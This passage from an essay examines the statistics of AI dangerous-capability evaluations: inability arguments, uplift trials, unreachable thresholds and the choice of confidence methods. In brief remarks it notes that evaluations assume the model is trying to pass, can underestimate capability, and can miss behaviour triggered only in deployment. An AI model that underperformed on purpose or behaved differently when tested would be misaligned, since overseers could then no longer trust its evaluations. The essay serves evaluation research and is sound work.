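Kaur defines an evaluation's evidential ceiling as the largest shift that any single result could produce within a fixed testing budget. Two theorems follow from the formula for clean results. Together they show that a clean result within the budget can shift the odds by the required factor if the harm rate in question is above a certain minimum, but not if it is below. The second part is the impossibility result mentioned earlier. With a budget of 100,000 prompts and a requirement that a clean result at least halve the odds, the minimum is about 1 in 72,000. Both theorems assume that the prompts are approximately independent trials.

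Kaur also calculates how often a model with a given harm rate would produce a clean result by luck. To keep this chance below 5%, an evaluator needs 299 prompts if the harm rate is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. Clearing a model at a 1% threshold also takes 299 tasks, because both figures come from the same formula.

Kaur compared these requirements with eight widely used evaluation suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 prompts. Seven of the eight meet the requirement for a harm rate of 1%, but none meets it for 0.1%. On AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful responses 59% of the time. Kaur concludes that the suites are adequate for common kinds of harm but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

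The audit has limits, most of which Kaur states. It assumes the same harm rates for every suite and so distinguishes them only by size, although they measure different things. XSTest includes 250 safe prompts that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The mathematics is elementary, and the central bound comes from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company. The company may have an interest in one of the paper's conclusions, that skilled attacks can be much better evidence than fixed lists of prompts, but readers can check the calculations themselves.

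As an alternative to a fixed 5% level, Kaur also derives the required strength of evidence from how bad each possible mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses seem equally likely beforehand, the clean result has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 9,204 at 0.1%. A developer using this method has to state how bad each mistake would be, which a written default doesn't require.

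### Can a small evaluation support an inability argument?

A company that says a model is safe because it did badly on dangerous tasks is making what safety researchers call an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes this as the claim that the system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to. The argument can form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Nuclear and aviation engineers have used safety cases for years. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* notes that anyone who uses capability evaluations to show that a system is safe implicitly makes this argument.

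Developers usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), written with the UK institute, sets out the steps of such an explanation for cyberattacks. The developer first identifies the easiest ways the model could help an attacker, for example by letting a person without technical training find flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. It then chooses tasks that stand in for the real activity, often capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Finally, it runs the tasks and argues that the results show the model lacks the capability.

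One of their sample claims is that the system "did not score higher than the Cybersecurity Apprentice baseline" on a set of tasks. Reporting that score needs no statistics, but inferring from it that the model is less able than an apprentice does. Suppose that apprentices pass 20% of such tasks and the model fails all four that it attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40%, twice the apprentices' rate, would fail all four 13% of the time. The developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the model would pass fewer than 53% of such tasks.

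Goemans and colleagues might reply that they chose a qualitative standard, "no unacceptable cyber risk". They argue that nobody can yet evaluate quantitative risk thresholds reliably, and that tying test scores to one would suggest more rigour than exists. This is a good reason not to convert a score into a probability of catastrophe, but the comparison with apprentices is numerical whatever form the final claim takes. Their template also includes a list of "defeaters", or ways in which the evidence might fail to support a claim. A developer could list an empty clearance region there before running any tasks.

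Still, a small evaluation can support an inability argument if the tasks are easy enough. Suppose a model able to help with serious attacks would pass at least 90% of a set of basic tasks. The relevant threshold is then 90%, and the developer can clear a model at the 5% level if it fails two tasks out of two. With four tasks, the developer can clear a model that passes one. Kaur makes a similar point about expert attacks. If an attack would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, one failed attack is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%.

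These percentages are illustrative, and a developer would need evidence for its own. Kaur suggests running the test on a reference model known to have the capability. Laboratories often build such models, but according to Kaur they almost never report how often the test succeeds on them. Without that figure, both the 90% and the conclusion that two failures are enough are guesses.

Easy tasks also can't show that a model is safe once it can do them. A model that passes the basic tasks may be dangerous or merely competent, so the developer has to move to harder ones. But a dangerous model might pass only 20% of those, and ruling out that success rate takes at least 14 tasks instead of two. *Safety Cases* (2024) rates inability arguments as potentially strong if the developer can show a large margin of safety, but predicts that they will scale poorly as AI systems become more capable. The AI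 Security Institute likewise thinks that confidence in the argument should fall as results approach the threshold. One reason is that, with 14 tasks and a 20% threshold, a model with a true success rate of 1% has an 87% chance of failing every task, but a model with a rate of 10% has only a 23% chance, although it too is below the threshold.

Even with enough tasks, the argument depends on four further assumptions listed in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024). The developer must have thought of every relevant capability, the tasks must cover them all, the tasks must be realistic enough to predict what the model does in use, and the testers must have gotten performance close to the model's best. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study part of this problem mathematically, asking when a limited set of tests can support a guarantee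 about a whole family of tasks.

The assumption about the testers' skill is especially easy to get wrong. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish a lower limit on what a model can do, but never an upper limit. In its main example, testers using the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark found that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of a common type of software flaw. When a project called Naptime gave the same model better tools, the model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. With enough tasks, the first team could have used a sound statistical test to clear the model at a 20% threshold. That result would have been correct for the tools they used, but would have badly underestimated what the model could do with better ones.

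In drug research, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients.

All of this arithmetic also assumes that the model is trying to pass the tasks.

The strength of a clean result also depends on how closely the test conditions match those in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers models whose harmful behaviour depends on a trigger that is rare in testing but common in use. One example is a self-driving car that developers tested on very little snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region. An evaluator needs about 300 test cases to have a 95% chance of seeing a trigger that appears in 1% of them, in line with the rule of three. But if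 snow makes up 1% of the test and nearly all of the owner's driving, a car could pass all 300 test drives and still fail on most of its journeys.

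## When can a comparison of two small groups never reach its threshold?

Developers run uplift trials to measure how much a model would help a person, which its score on a set of tasks doesn't show. These trials compare people who have the model with a control group that usually has only the internet. Developers also compare new models with older ones. In both cases the trigger depends on two results, so there are more ways for the threshold to be impossible to reach than when it depends on one.

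### Four people with the model and four without

Suppose eight people attempt a laboratory task, and a random draw gives four of them access to the model. All four succeed, and the other four fail. Under the null hypothesis that the model makes no difference, the same four people would have succeeded anyway, and the draw happened to pick exactly them. As with the eight cups of tea, there are 70 possible picks, so Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 1/70, or 1.4%.

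With m people in each group, the smallest possible p-value is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose m people from 2m. The rank-sum test, which developers can use when participants get scores instead of a pass or a fail, has the same minimum. It ranks all participants by score and adds up the ranks of those who had the model. The result is most extreme when everyone with the model outscores everyone without it. If no two people tie, only one of the possible ways to divide the participants into the two groups produces that result.

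| People per group | Smallest one-sided p-value | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 0.40% | 0.79% |
| 6 | 0.11% | 0.22% |

With three people per group, a one-sided rule can trigger only if its threshold is "at most 5%" rather than "below 5%", and a two-sided rule can never trigger. A Bonferroni correction raises the minimum group size slowly, to five people for ten comparisons and seven for fifty.

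The groups don't have to be the same size. If each run is expensive, a developer can run a new model once on a task and compare its score with earlier runs of an older model. But the developer needs at least 19 earlier runs, because a single new run has a 1 in 20 chance of getting the highest score of the 20 by luck.

All these figures are for the easiest claim to support, that the model helps at all. A policy that acts only on convincing evidence that the model doubles people's success requires stronger results.

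### When hardly anyone succeeds

Two groups of a given size can reach their lowest possible p-value only when the right number of people succeed. If each group has eight people and only three of the sixteen complete the task, there are 560 possible sets of three, and 56 of them fall entirely within the group that had the model. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 10%, so no split of the three successes can be significant. With four successes, the smallest possible p-value is 70/1,820, or 3.8%.

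| People per group | 3 successes in all | 4 successes in all | 5 successes in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.3% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 10.0% | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 10.5% | 4.3% | 1.6% |
| 25 | 11.7% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| 75 | 12.2% | 6.0% | 2.9% |

Within each column, the p-values rise as the groups grow. When the groups are very large, each success is about equally likely to fall in either one, so the minimum p-value approaches 0.5 raised to the number of successes, or 12.5% for three successes and 3.1% for five. Recruiting more people lowers the minimum only if it produces more successes.

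Rare failures cause the same trouble. If thirteen of the sixteen people complete the task, the three failures can't be split significantly either.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot trial that came close to this limit. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it finished all three days of work. Fisher's test gives that result a p-value of 26%. If all four successes had been in the model group, the p-value would have been 2.4%.

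Participants who failed could try once more, and four of the five people with the model eventually succeeded. The paper gives a final count of three out of five for the control group, but the successes it reports across the two attempts add up to only two. This discrepancy determines whether the final result could have been significant. The smallest p-value that any split of the successes between the groups could give is 2.4% if two controls succeeded, making six successes in total, and 8.3% if three did, making seven.

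Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and the outcome is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail where participants get stuck and how they use the model. That seems right for a pilot, and they learned a good deal from theirs, including that an earlier version of the assistant kept telling people to press a red button that didn't exist. But a company that has promised to act at a threshold still has to specify which observations would make it act.

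They also advise choosing a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because a model can't add much if most people succeed without it. But if the task is so hard that people with the model fail too, there are few successes to compare.

This is roughly what happened in the largest public trial of the kind. The research group Active Site ran it in the summer of 2025, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum and others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Over eight weeks, 153 novices worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI tools.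 Graders didn't know who had used a model.

The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing three tasks: growing human cells, assembling two pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Of the 77 people with models, 4 did so, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The one-sided p-value was 0.759.

With nine successes in all, the trial could still have found a significant difference, but only if at least eight were in the model group. A split of seven to two has a p-value of 8.6%. The planners had expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, or about 45 successes in all. Hong and colleagues call the trial underpowered because it had far fewer successes than expected.

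A developer also could not have used the main result to show that models don't help much, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large reduction and a doubling.

The trial was more informative about partial progress. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the control group (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the p-value was 0.025. The team also split the later tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks after the fact estimated about a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. None of these results was the main outcome, so they are weaker evidence than a planned test would have been. But they suggest that a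 developer who expects few complete successes should define a graded outcome in advance.

### OpenAI's disputed correction

An earlier argument about multiple comparisons concerned OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which reports a study of GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet, making four groups of 25. Everyone did five written research tasks, one for each stage of making a biological weapon, and graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions.

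On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. OpenAI tested every measure separately for each task and each cohort, applied a Bonferroni correction, and found nothing significant. It concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". It added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that and made no correction.

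Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called the footnote "extremely dubious". He argued that the correction exists to stop researchers from trying many unrelated hypotheses and reporting the one that happens to succeed, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. He thought OpenAI had understated the risk, probably by accident, by splitting that question into many small ones and correcting for all of them. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also thought that "at most a mild uplift" might overstate what the study had found.

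The study had five measures, five tasks and two cohorts. If OpenAI corrected for all fifty combinations, each test had a significance level of 0.1%. A rank-sum test on two groups of 25 could still have met that level, because its smallest possible p-value is about 1 in 126 trillion. The correction made uplift in the average scores much harder to detect, but not impossible.

OpenAI also counted the people who scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, which it treated as a level of concern. Marcus points out that in the formulation task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score and one of the 25 without, which he reads as a fourfold increase. But under Fisher's test a split of four to one has a p-value of 17%, and even five to none would have given 2.5%. Dividing a 5% error rate among five tasks and two cohorts leaves 0.5% for each comparison. No split of five high scorers can reach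 that, and it would take at least seven. (OpenAI used Barnard's test for these counts, which doesn't treat the total number of high scorers as fixed and so gives somewhat different p-values.) With a cutoff of 9 or 10 points, so few people qualified on most tasks that OpenAI found the analysis uninformative.

Marcus also argues that experts with the model did better on all five tasks at the 8-point cutoff. Five coin tosses all come up heads only 1 time in 32, or 3.1%. That is the smallest p-value five comparisons can produce, and a two-sided test would double it to 6.25%. The calculation also treats the tasks as independent, although the same 50 experts did all of them. If a few especially able people were assigned to the model group by chance, they would raise its results on every task.

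His argument is stronger for total accuracy, which was the natural test for a study meant as a "tripwire", but OpenAI raised that test in a footnote, after seeing the data. If OpenAI had named total accuracy in advance as the one result that counts, it would not have needed to correct for testing several results. OpenAI itself wrote that standard methods guard against false alarms, while in this field a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

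Tarone's procedure, which leaves untestable comparisons out of a Bonferroni correction, suits trials like this one. Each comparison's smallest attainable p-value depends on the total number of participants who succeed, so researchers can't know it from the design alone. They can calculate it once they know that total, before anyone reveals which participants had the model. The total doesn't show which group did better, so using it doesn't bias the test.

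Suppose a developer makes ten comparisons with 25 people per group. In six of them, at most four people succeed in total, so the p-value can't fall below 5.5%. In the other four, at least six people succeed, and the smallest possible p-value is 1.1% or lower. A Bonferroni correction tests each of the ten comparisons at 0.5%, while Tarone's procedure counts only these four and tests them at 1.25%. If one comparison has six successes, all in the model group, the result is significant under Tarone's procedure but not under Bonferroni. The six comparisons with few successes can't reach significance under either.

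### Two models on the same tasks

When a developer gives two models the same tasks, it can compare them task by task. Tasks that both models pass or both fail don't help show which is better, so the test uses only the tasks on which they differ. If the models are equally good, each of those tasks is as likely to favour one as the other, so the arithmetic is the same as for a 50% threshold. With n such tasks, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 × 0.5ⁿ. A two-sided test at the 5% level therefore needs at least six of these tasks to reach significance, and a one-sided test needs at least five.

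The number of tasks in the evaluation doesn't appear in this formula. If an older model passes 26 of 30 tasks, a newer one can beat it on at most four. Even a perfect score would give a one-sided p-value of 6.25%, so the developer can never show that the newer model is better. The same is true if the older model passes 996 of 1,000 tasks.

Readers often see only the totals, which don't show the tasks on which the models differed. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, examined what can be concluded from totals alone in tests of programs that control robot arms, where new papers regularly announce record scores. For each announcement, they asked whether the improvement would be significant under at least one set of individual results consistent with the published scores, and whether it would be significant under every such set.

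Their test divides the improvement by an estimate of its random variation and calls the result significant if the ratio is above 1.645, the usual cutoff for a one-sided 5% test. The improvement is known from the totals, but the variation isn't. It is smallest if the new program loses none of the old one's successes and gains all its extra ones on as few tasks as possible. For a program with L extra successes, on a benchmark with S trials of each task, the result can be significant only if

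L > 1.645 × √[ S/(S − 1) × (L − L²/S) ]

as long as L is no greater than S. With 50 trials per task and two extra successes, the right-hand side is 2.30, so significance is impossible. With three it is 2.79, so significance is possible. The minimum is three for any benchmark with at least five trials per task, however many tasks there are.

LIBERO, the most popular of the benchmarks studied, has suites of 500 trials, 50 for each of ten tasks. A gain of fewer than three successes on a suite, or 0.6 percentage points, can't be significant. The best published score on one suite is 99.8%, which is one failure, so no future program can be significantly better under this test. On SimplerEnv, another of the benchmarks, the best score is 97.9%, or 94 of 96 trials, and the two remaining failures are also too few to allow a significant improvement.

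Jiang and colleagues found that the published scores are enough to establish significance for only 19.8% of record claims on LIBERO and 19.7% on SimplerEnv, compared with 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. The remaining claims may still be correct, and the individual results might settle some of them, so the team wants benchmarks to require those results along with the average.

Their cutoff comes from a large-sample approximation and is lenient for small improvements. Three wins and no losses, for example, have an exact one-sided p-value of 12.5%. When two language models attempt the same pass-or-fail tasks, published totals can be enough to rule out a significant improvement under the exact test. If the newer model passes fewer than five more tasks than the older one, the difference cannot be significant at the 5% level, whatever the individual results.

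### Uplift beyond the top of the scale

Some thresholds can't be reached no matter how many people take part. Suppose a trial scores people from 0 to 1, the control group averages 0.5, and the developer will act if the model more than doubles the average score. Even if everyone with the model scores 1, the average only doubles, so the result can't cross the threshold. In general, if the control group averages c, the largest possible ratio between the two averages is 1/c and the largest possible difference is 1 − c.

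Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, appears to have had such a threshold. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's threat analysis had found that a total uplift of at least 5 times, "or raw uplift ≥ 0.8", would create significant additional risk, while an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable.

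The control group averaged 25%. People with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, which Anthropic reports as uplifts of 2.53 and 1.70 times. With a control average of 25%, the largest possible ratio is 4 and the largest possible difference is 0.75, so even a group that wrote flawless plans would have missed both thresholds.

This calculation assumes that "total uplift" means the ratio of the two averages and "raw uplift" the difference between them. Anthropic doesn't define either term, but its reported figures match the ratio. Under these definitions, both marks can be reached only when the control group averages 20% or less. At exactly 20%, the group with the model needs a perfect score to reach either mark, and that score reaches both. If "raw uplift" instead meant the score of the group with the model, 0.8 would have been within reach.

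The control average is also uncertain with so few people. Anthropic reports it as 25% ± 13% but doesn't say what the ± means. If the control group had averaged 12%, an uplift of 5 times would have required a score of only 60%. So a developer can't be sure of the ceiling before the trial, but can estimate it well from an earlier trial or a small pilot of the control group.

The unreachable thresholds did no harm in this case because Anthropic required evidence that the model was safe before it would release it without stronger safeguards. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out a dangerous capability, so it released the model with the stronger ASL-3 safeguards. If the policy had required an uplift of 5 times before adding those safeguards, no score could have triggered them with that control average.

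A later trial had a threshold that was possible to reach, and the model came close. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes how experts with PhDs wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Before the trial, Anthropic registered two results that it would treat as an important signal. One was an average score more than twice the control group's. The other was an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18, where even one would probably ruin the protocol.

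Experts with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.668, or 1.97 times the control average, with 5.8 critical failures. That puts the control average at about 0.34, so even a perfect score of 1 would have been only about 2.9 times as high. The model group needed an average of about 0.68 to pass the threshold of 2 times the control average, and missed it by about 0.01. Anthropic's account gives no group sizes, and the rule compared the averages without a significance test. With different participants, the model group could easily have passed.

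The highest possible ratio had also fallen since the previous trial. In the Claude Opus 4 version of the same exercise, people had two days instead of four. The model group averaged 0.498, or 1.82 times the control average, so the controls must have averaged about 0.27 and the highest possible ratio was about 3.7. It fell because the extra two days raised the control average. Anthropic rightly compared each model with its own control group, since the extra time presumably helped the people with Claude too. But if control groups keep improving, through more time or better tools, a doubling becomes impossible once they average above 0.5. The limit on critical failures avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the control group.

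The same ceiling applies to pass-or-fail tasks. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 42 of the 76 people without models succeeded at cell culture. Even if all 77 people with models had succeeded, the ratio of success rates would have been 1.81, below a threshold of 2. On the full sequence of three tasks, only 5 of the 76 people without models succeeded, so the ratio could have reached 15.

Comparing odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, is one way to remove the upper limit. If 50% of the control group and 90% of the model group succeed, the ratio of success rates is 1.8, but the odds are 1 and 9, so the odds ratio is 9. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, probably used this measure for their headline result. They gave biology novices computer-based tasks from eight benchmarks, in one cohort of 10 people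 and another of 47, and report that those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. That is higher than the largest improvement on any single benchmark, which was about 4 times. An overall ratio of accuracies would normally be lower than the largest individual ratio, whereas an odds ratio can easily be higher.

A developer therefore has to specify which ratio a threshold uses. In the Claude Opus 4 trial, scores of 63% and 25% differ by a factor of 2.5. If the developer treated them as success rates and compared the odds, the factor would be 5.1, just above the threshold of 5. Odds aren't a natural measure here because these are rubric scores, not success rates. But a reader who saw only "uplift ≥ 5×" could reasonably conclude either that the result met the threshold or that it didn't.

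Anthropic has since moved away from marks of this kind. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, it puts less emphasis on whether a single test can rule a dangerous capability in or out, and more on an overall judgement of risk. It still runs uplift trials, including one in which biology PhD graduates used the model to plan catastrophic scenarios. None of the graduates produced a plan without critical shortcomings, while experts consistently produced largely feasible ones. Anthropic counted this as evidence that the model had not reached the threshold for help with novel weapons.

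## Does the answer depend on how the uncertainty is calculated?

Most of the calculations so far use exact tests or the matching exact bounds. Evaluators also use other methods, and with only a few tasks, the choice of method can determine whether a perfect score triggers the threshold.

Suppose a developer has seven tasks and has promised to act if it is 95% confident that the model's true success rate is above a 70% threshold. The model passes all seven. The table compares six ways of calculating the confidence. The last column gives the chance that a model with a true success rate of exactly 70% would cause a false alarm if the developer ran only the minimum number of tasks that method needs to be able to trigger the threshold.

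| Method | 95% lower bound after 7 of 7 | Triggers? | Fewest tasks that can trigger | False-alarm rate with that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.65 | no | 9 | 4.0% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.69 | no | 8 | 5.8% |
| Wilson | 0.72 | yes | 7 | 8.2% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.77 | yes | 6 | 11.8% |
| Normal approximation | 1.00 | yes | 1 | 70% |
| Bootstrap over tasks | 1.00 | yes | 1 | 70% |

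### What each method does with a perfect score

The exact method doesn't trigger here, even if the model passes all seven tasks. A model with a true pass rate of 70% would pass all seven 8.2% of the time, and the exact method allows a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

The normal approximation relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. To get the lower bound, the developer subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the observed score p̂, where each standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). After a perfect score, even a single pass on a single task, p̂ is 1, so the standard error is zero and the lower bound is 100%. According to *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion* (2021), the method controls the errors on each side only with more than 40 successes and more than 40 failures. A model that passes 90% of its tasks would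 have to attempt over 400 to meet that condition.

To use the bootstrap, the developer draws seven results at random from the seven observed, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score. The developer repeats this thousands of times and takes the 5th percentile of the scores as the lower bound. If all seven observed results are passes, every recalculated score is 100%, so the lower bound is also 100%.

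Wilson's method also uses a bell curve, but it takes the standard error from each candidate success rate p instead of from the observed score. The lower bound is the rate at which a perfect score lies exactly z standard errors above p:

1 − p = z√(p(1 − p)/n), which gives p = n/(n + z²).

For a one-sided 95% bound, z is 1.645, so the bound is 7/(7 + 2.71) = 0.72. The lower end of a two-sided 95% interval uses z = 1.96 and is 0.65, which is too low to trigger the threshold. Wilson's bound is an approximation, and it can be a poor one for very short tests. For example, with a 50% threshold, the one-sided bound triggers after three passes out of three, which a model with a true pass rate of 50% achieves 12.5% of the time.

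A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each success rate was before the test. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After seven passes, it gives a probability of 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94.2%, that the true rate exceeds 70%, just short of the required 95%. The exact test uses 0.7⁷ instead of 0.7⁸, so the uniform prior has the same effect as one extra pass. This allows the four-task evaluation with a 50% threshold to trigger, because four passes give a probability of 96.9%. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. With that prior, seven passes give a 97.7% probability that the true rate exceeds 70%, and the threshold triggers. Two developers with the same seven passes could therefore both calculate correctly but reach opposite conclusions because they chose different priors.

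These probabilities hold only for someone who accepts the prior. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying the risk of AI agents, points out that a Bayesian bound does not limit a procedure's error rate at each fixed true rate. A developer who wants the false-alarm rate has to calculate it separately.

### Why triggering is not a merit in itself

With seven tasks and a 70% threshold, the four methods that can trigger do so only on a perfect score, so all four have the same false-alarm rate of 8.2%. The developer could have gotten the same rule from an exact test at a 10% significance level. Switching to Wilson's method accepts the extra false alarms without making them explicit.

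The methods give different answers at higher thresholds. If the threshold is 90%, seven passes out of seven still trigger it under the normal approximation and the bootstrap, although a model with a true pass rate of exactly 90% would pass all seven tasks 48% of the time. The same result doesn't trigger it under Wilson's method, which gives a lower bound of 72%.

The collapse of the interval to a single point is more dangerous when the model fails every task. After four failures out of four, the normal approximation and the bootstrap both give an upper bound of 0%, so a developer who used either would clear the model at any threshold. But a model with a true success rate of 20% fails all four tasks 41% of the time.

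The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), measured how often each kind of interval misses the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random and, for each rate, simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths from 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap's also fell short of 95%. On a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some of the normal intervals had no width and others extended below 0% or above 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

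Their main simulation favours the Bayesian method because it draws the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. This guarantees that, on average, Bayesian intervals contain the true rate as often as they should. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones. But these figures are all averages over many possible success rates, and a developer with a threshold cares most about models close to it. For seven tasks and a 70% threshold, Wilson's method gives a false-alarm rate of 8.2% at the threshold, regardless of its average performance.

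*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* reached similar conclusions from its own simulations. It recommends Wilson's interval for a single pass-or-fail score and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items, because they were overconfident in nearly every case. Its accompanying software reports no statistics below 15 items, which would exclude many dangerous capability evaluations.

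### Rules on the raw score

A developer can also skip the confidence calculation and act on the score itself. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes such a rule. The evaluator groups tasks by difficulty and plots the model's success rate at each level. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which this success rate crosses a preset mark, such as 10%.

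Rules of this kind can almost always trigger, except when the threshold is above the highest possible score, like the fivefold uplift that no group could have reached in Anthropic's trial. But the rules don't limit the chance of error. Suppose the developer has 12 tasks and acts if the model passes more than half. A model with a true success rate of 50% passes seven or more 39% of the time, and even a model with a true rate of 40% does so 16% of the time.

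Irregular's 10% mark has the same weakness if there are few tasks at each level. With five tasks and one run at each, a single pass makes the measured success rate 20%. A model whose true rate is 5% passes at least one task 23% of the time, and a model whose true rate is 20% passes none 33% of the time. Irregular recommends running each evaluation several times, which reduces the part of this error that comes from the model's inconsistency between runs.

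Every raw-score rule is in effect a significance test, but nobody has chosen its significance level. With 12 tasks and a 50% threshold, a model whose true success rate is exactly 50% will trigger a false alarm 39% of the time if the rule requires at least seven passes, 19% for eight, 7% for nine and 2% for ten. Developers can calculate these rates beforehand and choose a cutoff that suits the consequences of an alarm. A 39% rate may be acceptable if an alarm only leads to a week of further testing, but it is harder to defend if the alarm stops a release.

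For a model exactly at the 50% threshold, adding tasks doesn't lower the false-alarm rate of a "more than half" rule, which approaches 50% as the number of tasks grows. More tasks do reduce errors for models further from the threshold. A 40% model, for example, will seldom score above half on a long test.

### Five tasks, a hundred runs

Writing new tasks takes a lot of work, so a developer may prefer to run the existing ones many times. Suppose it has five tasks and an 80% threshold. If the model attempts each task once, even a perfect score has a p-value of 33%, which is too high to trigger the threshold. The developer then runs every task 20 times, and the model succeeds in all 100 runs.

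Whether that counts as a hundred results or five depends on what the developer wants to claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., February 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates two measures. "Benchmark accuracy" is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is its performance on all the questions that could have been in the set.

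If the claim concerns only these five tasks, every run counts as evidence. A model that averages 80% on them passes 100 independent runs in a row about twice in ten billion attempts. Three runs per task would have been enough, since passing all 15 gives a p-value of 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5%. This holds even if the tasks differ in difficulty, because among models with the same average, one with equal success rates on all five tasks is the most likely to pass every run. So the trigger region, which was empty with one run per task, is not empty with three.

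For the claim about a wider class of tasks, however, more runs do not lower the smallest attainable p-value unless the developer assumes something about how success rates vary from task to task. For example, a model that always solves 80% of all such tasks and never solves the rest has a true success rate exactly at the threshold. It passes all 100 runs if it can solve all five chosen tasks, which has a 33% chance (0.8⁵), the same as with one run per task. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes, even someone who knew a model's exact success probability on every tested task would remain uncertain about the untested ones.

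Real models are usually less extreme, and survey statisticians have a formula for the cases in between. If there are m runs at each task, and ρ is the intra-task correlation (how alike two runs at the same task tend to be), the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials. With 20 runs at each of five tasks and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the 100 runs are equivalent to about 9.5 independent trials. More runs per task would barely help, because the equivalent number can never exceed 5/0.5 = 10. A perfect score on nine independent trials is enough to trigger a 70% threshold, but an 80% threshold takes 14. If all 100 runs passed, they would therefore trigger the 70% threshold but not the 80% one. This is only a rough guide, because the design effect describes the spread of average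 scores and not the exact probability of a perfect score.

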